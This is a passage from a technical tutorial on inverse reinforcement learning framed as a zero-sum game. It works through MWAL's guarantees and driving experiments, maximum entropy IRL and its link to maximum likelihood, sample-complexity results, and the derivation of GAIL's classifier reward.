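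Line 9 is the reward player's move. Because β is below 1, the weight shrinks fastest for features where the learner is furthest ahead of the expert. After line 6 rescales the weights, more of the reward is on features where the learner is behind or only slightly ahead. Line 7 is the policy player's best response.

The reward player is therefore the no-regret side, as Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) also describe it in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues call MWAL primal, which fits only their own pseudocode, where the policy player trains on the average of all past rewards and the reward player responds to the latest policy.

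### The guarantee and the number of rounds

With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture satisfies

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε

where V is value under the true reward. This holds if

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

Here ε′ is at most a third of ε, and smaller if the policies or estimates are imperfect. The formula also covers a true reward that no weighted sum of the features matches exactly. If the closest sum is off by up to 0.01 in each state and γ is 0.9, the error adds 0.2 to ε.

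For k = 10, ε′ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first condition gives 9 × 2.303 / 0.0002, or about 104,000 rounds. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. With that many rounds, β is about 0.993, so the ratio between two weights changes by at most 0.7% per round. The second condition requires about 120,000 recordings for 95% confidence.

These bounds cover the worst case among all decision processes with ten features, and MWAL can be much faster in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) ran it on a 24 × 24 grid with 64 features, and it reached 95% of the expert's value in about 14 seconds on a desktop computer. However, the worst-case figure of 104,000 rounds seems too low, because line 3 divides the differences by 4 and the proof in Syed's thesis does not restore this factor when it converts the scores back into values. Restoring it would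 raise the number of rounds about sixteenfold.

The bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of features k as O(ln k) for MWAL and O(k ln k) for the projection algorithm. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples MWAL's bound and multiplies the projection algorithm's by more than 100. Each round takes about the same work in both algorithms. Syed also gives a variant of the projection algorithm that uses the plain average of past policies and needs O(k) rounds. In the two-route game, this variant makes the same ten crossings as in the earlier table.

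The comparison changes when the aim is high accuracy. Zahavy and colleagues point out that methods based on a no-regret player, such as MWAL, need a number of rounds at least proportional to 1/ε². They modified the projection algorithm to take "away steps", which remove weight from earlier policies that proved unhelpful. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), but the result still imitates the expert.

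### The driving simulator

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway with random traffic. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly, and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

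| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied both the fast expert and the bad one. Trained on the fast expert, MWAL collided less than half as often as the expert did. Trained on the bad expert, it never collided or drove off the road.

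For the bad expert, v* is positive. MWAL's policy is faster, crashes less and stays on the road, so it is better than the expert's on every feature and scores higher under any permitted weights.

With the fast expert, the guarantee does not explain the improvement. No policy can be faster than the expert, so if the reward player puts all the weight on speed, the learner can at best match the expert. So v* is 0, and a learner that still crashed 1.1 times per second would satisfy the guarantee. Syed explains the remaining collisions in the same way: a learner that slowed down to avoid them would score lower than the expert if only speed counted.

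The drop from 1.1 to 0.5 comes from how MWAL updates its weights. Line 9 shrinks a weight but never makes it zero, so every reward includes some credit for avoiding collisions. If two policies are equal in speed and time on the road, the one with fewer collisions always scores higher.

Another experiment in Syed's thesis is consistent with this explanation. It compares MWAL with a linear program that has the same worst-case guarantee but no such preference among tied policies. Both learned from a fast driver, and Syed scored their policies under 10,000 random sets of reward weights. MWAL averaged 9.83, the linear program 8.84 and the driver 8.25. The order was the same for two other drivers, one who avoided collisions and one who stayed on the road. Syed suspects MWAL did better because it tends to improve the second-worst feature, and those after it, as well as the worst.

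### When the signs are unknown

MWAL can beat the expert because the designer has specified that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. If the designer gets one of these signs wrong, the true reward may lie outside the class and the guarantee may fail. For example, a passenger who prefers slow driving could be worse off with MWAL, which drives at medium speed, than with the bad expert, who drives slowly.

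A designer who isn't sure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negation. Suppose the operator in the machine example doesn't know whether running the machine is good, and adds minus the number of steps the machine runs as a third feature. The policy that always repairs the machine scores −2.25 on this feature and the expert scores −1.75. The reward player can now put all the weight on the new feature, which leaves the learner 0.5 behind the expert. If the learner ran the machine less than the expert, the reward player would put the weight on the original feature instead. Only a learner that matches the expert's 1.75 steps doesn't fall short on either feature, so v* falls to 0.

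Syed proves that, in general, an optimal learner must match the expert on any feature whose negation is also included. It can still outperform the expert on the other features. When every feature's negation is included, v* is 0 and MWAL imitates the expert, as the projection algorithm does. Including every negation also lets MWAL represent Abbeel and Ng's reward class, though it roughly doubles the number of features.

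The choice of features determines how much the learner depends on the expert. With a single feature of known sign, the reward is known and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a feature for every state and another for its negation, the learner knows nothing about the reward and has to copy how often the expert visits each state. The features' scale also matters, because the reward player compares shortfalls on different features directly. Syed gives a small matrix in which rescaling some rows changes which strategy is optimal.

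### Learning without an expert

Known signs also allow MWAL to run without demonstrations. Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the learner maximises its own value under the least favourable weights:

max_ψ min_w w · μ(ψ)

In the simulator, MWAL produced the medium-speed driver in the last row of the table. Syed explains that a faster driver could not be sure of avoiding every car, and the reward player could then put all the weight on collisions. A slow driver who never crashed or left the road would have the same worst case as the medium-speed driver, since the speed feature never falls below 1/2 and the other two features never rise above 1/2. MWAL chooses the medium-speed driver because the weight on speed is never zero.

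### From a mixture to one policy

MWAL returns a mixture that may contain thousands of policies. Syed describes how to replace the mixture with a single policy of the same value by averaging the policies' occupancy measures and using the policy whose occupancy measure equals that average. The linear program avoids the mixture by searching directly for the best occupancy measure. It took 1.55 seconds on the 24 × 24 grid, about a ninth of MWAL's time, but it requires the transition rule.

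If the transition rule is unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating it from the expert's recordings. The estimate is reliable only for state-action pairs the expert visits often, so their model sends all others to a "dead state".

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) mentions decision processes with constraints as one of MWAL's later uses. Shani and colleagues replace MWAL's best response with a small policy update to avoid solving a decision process in every round.

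## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as the same game

Many policies usually match the expert's feature expectations. To choose among them, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to take the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They were modelling drivers' routes from noisy and imperfect data. The usual derivation doesn't involve a game, but it leads to the value gap with one extra term.

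### The most random policy that matches

The entropy of a probability distribution p is −Σ p(a) ln p(a). It is 0 for a choice made with certainty, 0.693 for a fair coin flip and 0.611 for the commuter's 70/30 split.

Suppose an episode covers two mornings, the only feature is the number of bridge crossings, and the commuter averages 1.4. A learner can match this average by taking the bridge with probability 0.7 each morning, or by always taking it on the first morning and taking it with probability 0.4 on the second. The total entropy is 1.222 for the first policy and 0.673 for the second policy. Under the maximum entropy rule, the learner chooses the first policy, since the feature count gives no reason to treat the mornings differently. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe such a choice as "the least committed"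 distribution that fits the constraints.

They also prove that the maximum entropy policy minimises a forecaster's worst-case loss. The forecaster announces a probability for each possible action and loses −ln of the probability given to the action that occurs. For example, a forecaster who says 70% each morning loses 1.222 on average against any commuter who averages 1.4 bridge crossings, and every other forecast loses more against at least one such commuter. This is also a zero-sum game, but it is separate from the game over rewards because its players are the forecaster and an opponent who picks the expert's behaviour.

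In longer episodes the relevant quantity is causal entropy, the expected sum of the entropies of the action choices:

H(π) = E[ −ln π(a₁ | s₁) − … − ln π(a_T | s_T) ]

"Causal" means that an action's probability may depend on past and present states but not on future ones. Unlike causal entropy, the entropy of the whole trajectory also counts randomness in the environment. In the machine example, it would give an operator a bonus of 0.693 for running the machine early in the episode, only because nobody can predict whether it will break. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) keeps the causal restriction when it extends the method to large populations of agents.

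*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that one way of extending the 2008 model to random transitions can predict behaviour that no policy can achieve. This extension weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities times e raised to its total reward. Suppose a traveller can reach a goal with reward 1 by a safe route, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5. Without discounting, the safe route has weight e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed shortcut almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that a third of trips will be successful shortcuts and almost none will be failed ones, which is impossible because the shortcut fails half the time. With deterministic transitions, trajectory entropy equals causal entropy and the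 problem does not arise.

### Multipliers as reward weights

The task is now to maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E, where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert. The standard method for constrained problems attaches a multiplier w_i to each constraint and forms the Lagrangian:

L(π, w) = H(π) + w · (μ(π) − μ_E)

The policy maximises L and the multipliers minimise it. If the policy collects too little of some feature, a large positive multiplier on that feature can push L down without limit, so only a policy that matches every feature exactly avoids the penalty.

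For the reward f = w · φ, where φ is the list of features, w · μ(π) is the value J(π, f). Reversing the sign of L to fit the convention used so far gives

min_π max_w J(expert, f) − J(π, f) − H(π)

This Lagrangian is the value gap minus the learner's entropy. The multipliers are the reward player's weights, and the policy player gets a bonus for acting randomly. In their lecture notes, Swamy and colleagues describe the Lagrangian as an entropy-regularised version of the inverse reinforcement learning game. Many papers multiply the bonus by a coefficient α, and setting α = 0 recovers the original game.

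The weights here are unbounded, whereas Syed and Schapire's must sum to 1. Unbounded weights force the policy to match the expert exactly, but they can also leave the reward player without a best choice. Ziebart and colleagues assume that some policy matches the expert and gives every action a positive probability. This can fail in a small sample. Ten recorded crossings by the 70/30 commuter will all be by bridge about 3% of the time, and then no finite weights are optimal, because increasing w_B − w_T always improves the fit. Bounding the weights or penalising large ones solves this, as it did in the original game.

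### Soft value iteration

For a fixed reward, the policy player has to maximise J(π, f) + αH(π). We can solve this backwards from the last step. In state s, the player picks action probabilities p to maximise

Σ p(a) f(s, a) − α Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Let Z be the sum of exp(f(s, a)/α) over all actions, and let q(a) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Z. The expression then equals

α ln Z − α Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. So q is the unique best choice, and its value is α ln Z.

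At earlier steps, the player also has to consider the future. Let V_t(s) be the best achievable reward plus entropy bonus from step t onwards, with V = 0 after the last step. The same argument applies with f(s, a) replaced by Q_t(s, a), the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

Q_t(s, a) = f(s, a) + E[ V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a ]

V_t(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)/α)

π_t(a | s) = exp( (Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)) / α )

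This procedure is soft value iteration, and the policy it produces is the soft-optimal policy for f. Ordinary value iteration uses the largest Q in place of the logarithm of the sum.

In the earlier machine example, the reward is 4 for a run and −2 for a repair, and α = 1. We also assume that a working machine stays in working order when left idle. At the last step, the soft-optimal operator repairs a broken machine with probability only 0.12, because there is no time left to run it. One step earlier, the probability is 0.87. Ordinary value iteration would give 0 and 1, respectively.

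The reward player then moves the weights in the direction μ_E − μ(π). To compute μ(π), a forward pass starts from the initial state probabilities and calculates how often the policy reaches each state. Gleave and Toyer's version of the algorithm alternates between solving for the policy exactly and taking one such gradient step, so it follows the dual schedule.

### The two-route reward with an entropy bonus

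In the two-route game, let v = w_B − w_T. With α = 1, the soft-optimal learner takes the bridge with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

This equals 0.7 only when v = ln(7/3), or about 0.847. If the weights have to sum to 1, they are 0.924 for the bridge and 0.076 for the tunnel. This reward encodes the commuter's behaviour, unlike the constant equilibrium reward of the original game, because solving the entropy-regularised problem with it recovers the 70/30 split.

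The reward encodes the expert's behavior only in combination with the entropy coefficient α. Without the entropy bonus, the same reward makes the learner take the bridge every day. The required reward difference is 0.847·α, so as α goes to zero, the difference vanishes and the reward becomes constant, as in the original game. If the weights are bounded, a large α can put the required difference out of reach. With α = 2, the reward player needs v = 1.69, but weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1 allow at most v = 1, so the learner takes the bridge on only 62% of days.

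The bonus also stops the cycling, because a small change in reward now causes only a small change in policy. Suppose v starts at 0 and the reward player adds 0.7 − p to it after each round. The learner's bridge share rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.59 and 0.61, and reaches 0.685 after ten updates. The latest policy approaches the expert's, so there is no need to average the earlier ones.

Even so, the demonstrations determine only the difference between the two weights, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. For longer episodes, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term. Such a term adds ψ_t(s) for the current state and subtracts the expected ψ_{t+1}(s′) for the next, so the additions cancel over an episode except for the starting state's.

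Because a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, the model can treat an expert's mistakes as chance. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter. They generated five flights of 100 steps by adding noise to a controller designed for hovering, then learned a cost function from the flights. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, performed poorly in the same test because no cost function had an optimal flight with the features of the noisy ones. The controller optimal for the maximum entropy cost did better than the demonstrations, as measured by the original cost. Ziebart and colleagues say that with quadratic costs like these, such a controller can never do worse in expectation.

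### The same method as maximum likelihood

Many papers describe the method without a second player. Each reward f has a soft-optimal policy π_f, which assigns a probability to each recorded action. Maximum likelihood picks the reward that maximizes the sum of ln π_f(a | s) over each recording, averaged across recordings. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) presents this as the commonly used formulation for problems with random transitions, and Ziebart and colleagues call their weights a maximum likelihood estimate.

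The two-route example shows how the descriptions fit together. With α = 1, the average log-likelihood of the commuter's choices is

0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p) = (0.7·w_B + 0.3·w_T) − ln(e^(w_B) + e^(w_T))

The first term on the right is the commuter's value. The second, ln Z, is the log of the likelihood's normalising constant. It is also the most that any learner can get from reward plus entropy, so it is the learner's term in the value gap after the policy player has given its best response. Maximising the likelihood and solving the game both give v = 0.847.

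For longer episodes, Gleave and Toyer show that the two objectives have the same gradient when the reward is linear in its weights. One step of their proof requires the demonstrations to follow the true transition probabilities exactly. A finite set of demonstrations generally doesn't, so they treat the result as a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

### Luck in the transitions

In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out the exact difference. Let J*(f) be the highest achievable value of J(π, f) + αH(π). The soft-optimal policy satisfies α ln π_f = Q − V, and adding this up along a recorded trajectory gives

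−α Σ ln π_f(a_t | s_t) = J*(f) − Σ f(s_t, a_t) + Σ Δ_t

The left side is the likelihood loss times α. The first two terms on the right are the game's loss, which is the negative of the reward player's payoff. The residual Δ_t is V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t], or how much better the next state turned out than expected. If the starting state is random, it has a residual too. In the machine example, the first run has a residual of +2.02 if the machine survives and −2.02 if it breaks.

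Residuals average to zero over the true distribution of trajectories, whatever the expert's policy, so the game and maximum likelihood are equivalent with unlimited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for any class of bounded rewards, including nonlinear ones, where Gleave and Toyer's feature-matching argument fails. If the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, every residual is zero and the equivalence holds on any dataset. For example, if eight of ten recorded crossings are by bridge, both methods return v = ln 4, or about 1.386.

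With random transitions and limited data, the game and maximum likelihood can give different answers. If the machine happens to break unusually rarely in the recordings, the operator runs it more often than the same policy would on average. In the game, the reward player raises the reward for running until the learner's expected number of runs matches the recorded count. Maximum likelihood depends only on what the operator did in the states that came up, so the rare breakdowns don't inflate its estimate of the reward for running.

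But the correction makes the optimisation harder, because the residuals can make the reward player's loss non-convex. Without them, the game's loss is linear in the reward for a fixed policy. J*(f) is the largest value over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so any local optimum the reward player finds is also global.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with states x and y and actions a and b. From x, action a always leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second step pays: action a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing. The single recording takes b in x, lands in y and takes a. With α = 1, the likelihood losses are:

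| θ_x | θ_y | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.480 |

The loss is not convex, because the middle row is halfway between the other two but has a higher loss than either. It is unclear whether any efficient algorithm can always solve the likelihood version when transitions are random, but two no-regret players are enough to solve the game.

### How many demonstrations the method needs

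The excess loss of a learned reward is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest loss in the reward class. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave a bound on excess loss that shrinks as 1/√n for n demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for linear rewards. At the population level, the excess loss is α times the excess KL divergence between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the learner's, so this excess divergence also shrinks as 1/n. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate when errors count more in directions that affect the loss more.

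The result requires bounded features, bounded weights and a positive entropy coefficient. Every change in the weights must also change the learner's behaviour. The two-route game violates this condition with two separate weights, because adding the same amount to both has no effect. It satisfies the condition when v is the only parameter. The number of demonstrations must also pass a threshold, although a second theorem removes the threshold but has a larger constant. The expert doesn't have to visit every state or be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If the expert isn't soft-optimal for any of these rewards, the theorem compares the learner with the best reward available.

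The improvement comes from the curvature of the loss. Sampling error changes the slope of the loss by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and earlier proofs gave a bound on the extra loss that was proportional to this change. With an entropy bonus, the loss curves upward around its minimum. A small change in slope then moves the minimum by a proportional distance, but the extra loss at the new point is proportional to the square of the change, or 1/n. Most of the proof shows that the curvature can't change too quickly near the minimum.

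For the commuter, the standard large-sample approximations with α = 1 are:

| Recorded crossings | Typical error in bridge share | Typical error in v | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.022 | 0.00005 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the divergence by a factor of 100 but the other two errors by a factor of only 10. The error in the bridge share equals the largest value gap when the weights sum to 1. So the fast rate doesn't apply to the learner's shortfall in reward, which still has the earlier 1/√n bound.

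They also prove a lower bound. Even when the expert's weights are already known to within a small neighbourhood, for large enough n any estimate of them has a squared error of at least a constant times αd/n, with probability at least one half, for some expert in that neighbourhood. Here d is the number of features. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class. Random transitions add a term to the upper bound to account for chance. They expect that maximum likelihood could avoid this term, but its loss may not be convex. Whether one algorithm can be both efficient to run and as accurate as possible is open, even for small problems with finitely many states.

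### How much of the method is a game

Swamy and colleagues tell their students that inverse reinforcement learning is "fundamentally game-theoretic" and more than a search for a reward that makes the expert look optimal. The second claim holds whether the problem is described as a game or as maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood also penalises a reward under which other behaviour does as well as the expert's, because the normalising constant subtracts what the learner could earn. In the two-route example, a constant reward has an average log-likelihood of −0.693, compared with −0.611 for the correct reward.

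The first part is harder to defend for this method. The policy player's best response has a formula, and substituting it into the payoff leaves a single maximisation over rewards. With deterministic transitions, maximum likelihood estimation gives the same answer from the same data without using the game. But computing the likelihood of each candidate reward still requires soft value iteration, which is how the policy player finds its best response.

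A converse result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weakens the claim further. They show that behavioural cloning, which is maximum likelihood over policies, is also a version of the game. Its reward class consists of the functions α ln p(a | s), one for each policy p that the cloner may choose. This holds on finite data even with random transitions. Under such a reward, the soft value of every state is zero, so the residuals vanish. In the two-route game with α = 1, the cloner's reward is ln 0.7 = −0.357 for the bridge and ln 0.3 = −1.204 for the tunnel, so the difference is again 0.847.

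Writing a method as a game therefore doesn't show that it does anything cloning can't. The reward class matters more. The cloner's rewards score each action on its own, so the policy player never has to plan for a delayed reward. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accordingly favour inverse reinforcement learning when a few features describe the reward but the policy is complicated, and cloning when a few features describe the policy but the reward is complicated. Each method has an error of order d/n when its own d-feature model fits the expert and transitions are deterministic.

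The game formulation helps when the model fits badly. If no permitted reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, the KL divergence may stay large however much data there is, and a guarantee based on it may be useless. The largest value gap still limits how much worse the learner does than the expert, as long as the true reward is in the class. The gap also makes sense without an entropy bonus, where the likelihood stops being useful because a learner that always takes the bridge gives probability zero to the commuter's first trip through the tunnel.

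## Generative adversarial imitation learning: a classifier as reward player

In most of the methods so far, a designer picks the features and the reward player chooses only their weights. In 2016, Ho and Ermon let the reward player choose any function of state and action, with a penalty ψ(f) to discourage extreme choices. Under one particular penalty, the reward player becomes a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. They named the method generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, because it resembles a GAN.

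### Learning a reward, then a policy

The usual procedure has two stages. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward f̃, and reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then finds a policy π̃ that does well under it. With costs converted to rewards, the stages are

f̃ = argmax_f min_π [ J(expert, f) − J(π, f) − ψ(f) − H(π) ]

π̃ = argmax_π [ J(π, f̃) + H(π) ]

where H is the causal entropy, as before. Ho and Ermon proved that π̃ also solves a single problem in which f̃ doesn't appear:

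min_π [ d_ψ(π) − H(π) ], where d_ψ(π) = max_f [ J(expert, f) − J(π, f) − ψ(f) ]

The value gap depends only on the reward and the difference between the two occupancy measures, so d_ψ measures how far apart the two measures are. Running both stages therefore amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, with a bonus for randomness, and the penalty determines how closeness is measured. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents imitation this way and calls the choice of distance central.

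A penalty that is zero inside a reward class and infinite outside it reduces the game to the ordinary one over that class. The table below applies several penalties to the two-route game, where the commuter takes the bridge on 70% of days and the learner on 50%.

| Penalty on the reward | Distance d_ψ | Value at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 for an exact match, otherwise infinite | infinite |
| Weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1 | Largest shortfall on any one feature | 0.2 |
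| Weight vector must have length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between feature expectations | 0.283 |
| Every reward must lie between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute differences in occupancy | 0.4 |
| (w_B − w_T)²/2 | Half the squared difference in bridge share | 0.02 |

Without a penalty, the learner has to match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon point out that this is impractical with limited recordings. Most state-action pairs in a large problem never appear in the recordings, and the learner would have to avoid them all. With a narrow reward class, however, the learner can close the gap without behaving like the expert, as the reckless driver did earlier. Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allowed exact imitation but still worked in large problems.

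### The saddle-point proof

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which requires the policy player's problem to be convex, but the problem isn't convex in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a driver reaches the bridge only by turning right at two junctions in a row, and reaching the bridge gives a reward of 1. If the driver turns right with probability p₁ at the first junction and p₂ at the second, the value is p₁p₂. Always turning right has value 1 and never turning right has value 0, so their average value is 1/2. Averaging their action probabilities gives 1/2 at each junction, and a value of only 1/4. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that value can fail to be concave for both raw action probabilities and the softmax form that neural networks use.

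Averaging the two drivers' occupancy measures instead gives a driver who turns right half the time at the first junction and, after doing so, always turns right at the second, because the driver who never turns right never reaches it. The averaged driver's value is exactly 1/2.

The set of possible occupancy measures is also convex. A list of nonnegative numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

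Σ_a ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the transition probabilities. In this equation, visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. The equation is linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Ho and Ermon show that the entropy bonus H is strictly concave in ρ, so the average of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the two have on average.

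Now write the payoff as a function of the occupancy measure and the reward:

L(ρ, f) = Σ f(s, a) · (ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ(s, a)) − ψ(f) − H(ρ)

In the matching problem, the policy player commits first and chooses the ρ* that minimises max_f L. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward player commits first and chooses the f̃ that maximises min_ρ L. L is convex in ρ and concave in f, and the set of occupancy measures is closed and bounded, so the game has the same value whichever player moves first. The pair (ρ*, f̃) is therefore an equilibrium, or saddle point, and ρ* is a best response to f̃. Reinforcement learning on f̃ also finds a best response to f̃. Because H is strictly concave, f̃ has only one best response, so both methods give the same occupancy measure and therefore the same policy.

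The last step fails without the entropy bonus, because L is then linear in ρ and can have many minimisers, as it did in the original two-route game. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* proves more generally that, for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the objective.

In a review posted online by NIPS, which accepted the paper in 2016, a reviewer asked for the conditions under which the order of moves can be swapped. The published proof of the main theorem states that the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact. For the case without a penalty, the reviewer also asked for Slater's condition, which concerns whether a solution lies away from the edge of the permitted set. This matters in practice because, as in the maximum entropy method, no finite reward is optimal if the expert never takes the tunnel.

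### Deriving the classifier

Ho and Ermon's penalty, converted from costs to rewards, applies to rewards that are positive everywhere and is infinite for all others:

ψ_GA(f) = E_expert[ f − log(1 − e^(−f)) ]

E_expert is an average over the expert's state-action pairs, and E_learner below is the same average over the learner's. The penalty on a single pair is lowest at f = log 2, or about 0.693. It rises without limit as f approaches zero and grows roughly linearly with f when f is large. Unlike a fixed reward class, ψ_GA depends on the demonstrations.

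Now define D(s, a) = e^(−f(s, a)), which lies between 0 and 1 because f is positive. The reward is then −log D and the cost is log D. The reward player's payoff has two parts:

value gap = E_learner[log D] − E_expert[log D]

penalty = −E_expert[log D] − E_expert[log(1 − D)]

Subtracting the penalty cancels the E_expert[log D] terms and leaves

E_learner[log D] + E_expert[log(1 − D)]

This is the standard training objective for a classifier that outputs the probability that a pair came from the learner. Training the classifier is therefore the same as maximising a penalised value gap. The expert's term, log(1 − e^(−f)) in terms of the reward, cannot exceed zero, so raising the reward on the expert's pairs increases the objective by less and less. This diminishing return takes the place of a bound on the reward class. The learner's term is −J(π, f), so the policy player still faces an ordinary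 reinforcement learning problem.

The meaning of a high D varies between implementations. In the 2016 paper, it means that the pair looks like the learner's. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), most modern implementations instead label the expert 1 and the learner 0, and the reward becomes −log(1 − D). The reward for a given pair is the same under both conventions.

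To find the best classifier, we can treat each state-action pair separately and maximise ρ_learner log D + ρ_expert log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s, a) = ρ_learner(s, a) / (ρ_learner(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a))

Let m be the average of the two occupancy measures. With this classifier, the payoff is

−log 4 + KL(ρ_learner ‖ m) + KL(ρ_expert ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is half the sum of these two KL divergences, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. Ho and Ermon use the name for the whole sum, so their value is twice the usual one. The payoff ranges from −log 4, or −1.386, when learner and expert match, to 0 when they have no state-action pairs in common.

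These formulas treat occupancy measures as probabilities, but an occupancy measure under the 2016 definition sums to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, as a NIPS reviewer noted. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) includes the missing factor of 1 − γ in the definition. The factor doesn't change the classifier, because it cancels in the ratio.

### The classifier on the two-route game

When the learner splits its crossings evenly, the best classifier assigns D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.417 to the bridge and D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625 to the tunnel. The rewards are −log 0.417 = 0.875 for the bridge and −log 0.625 = 0.470 for the tunnel. The value gap under these rewards is 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081 and the penalty is 1.425, so the payoff is 0.081 − 1.425 = −1.344. This is above the minimum of −1.386 by 0.042, which equals the sum of the two KL divergences.

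| Learner's bridge share | D on bridge | D on tunnel | Reward on bridge | Reward on tunnel | Sum of KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.470 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 0.462 | 0.571 | 0.773 | 0.560 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.629 | 0.916 | 0.013 |

The reward favours whichever route the learner takes less often than the commuter does, and the difference in reward between routes shrinks as the learner's choices approach the commuter's. If the learner never took the tunnel, D would be 0 there and the reward would be infinite. Santana notes that the classifier's final layer prevents this, because its output never reaches 0 or 1.

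When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.693 for both routes, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the converged discriminator is not a valid reward function. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which came after generative adversarial imitation learning, changes the discriminator's structure to keep a usable reward.

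An entropy bonus keeps some preference in the reward but moves the learner's behavior away from the commuter's. With a bonus of λH, the learner at the solution takes the bridge 57% of the time when λ = 1 and 67% when λ = 0.1. In the maximum entropy method, the reward could grow until the learner matched the expert despite the bonus, but here ψ_GA penalizes large rewards. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their test tasks. The theorem about recovering the policy from the final reward doesn't cover those runs, but GAIL doesn't need to recover the policy because it trains one directly.

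### The algorithm

Before training, GAIL needs a fixed set of expert recordings, a policy network and a classifier network, both with initial weights. It then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the classifier's weights to increase the average of log D over the learner's new pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's recordings.
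3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log D, and take a policy step that increases the total.

The third step credits each action with the total discounted reward from that action onwards, so an action that looks unlike the expert's can still be worthwhile if it leads to states where the learner behaves like the expert.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies averaged over the states in the sampled episodes. Without this limit, a noisy gradient estimate could ruin a policy in one step. In the two-route game, the first rewards are 0.875 for the bridge and 0.470 for the tunnel, so an unrestricted learner would switch to taking the bridge every day. A limited step might raise the probability of taking the bridge from 50% to 55%,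 and the classifier would then lower the bridge's reward to 0.821 and raise the tunnel's to 0.511.

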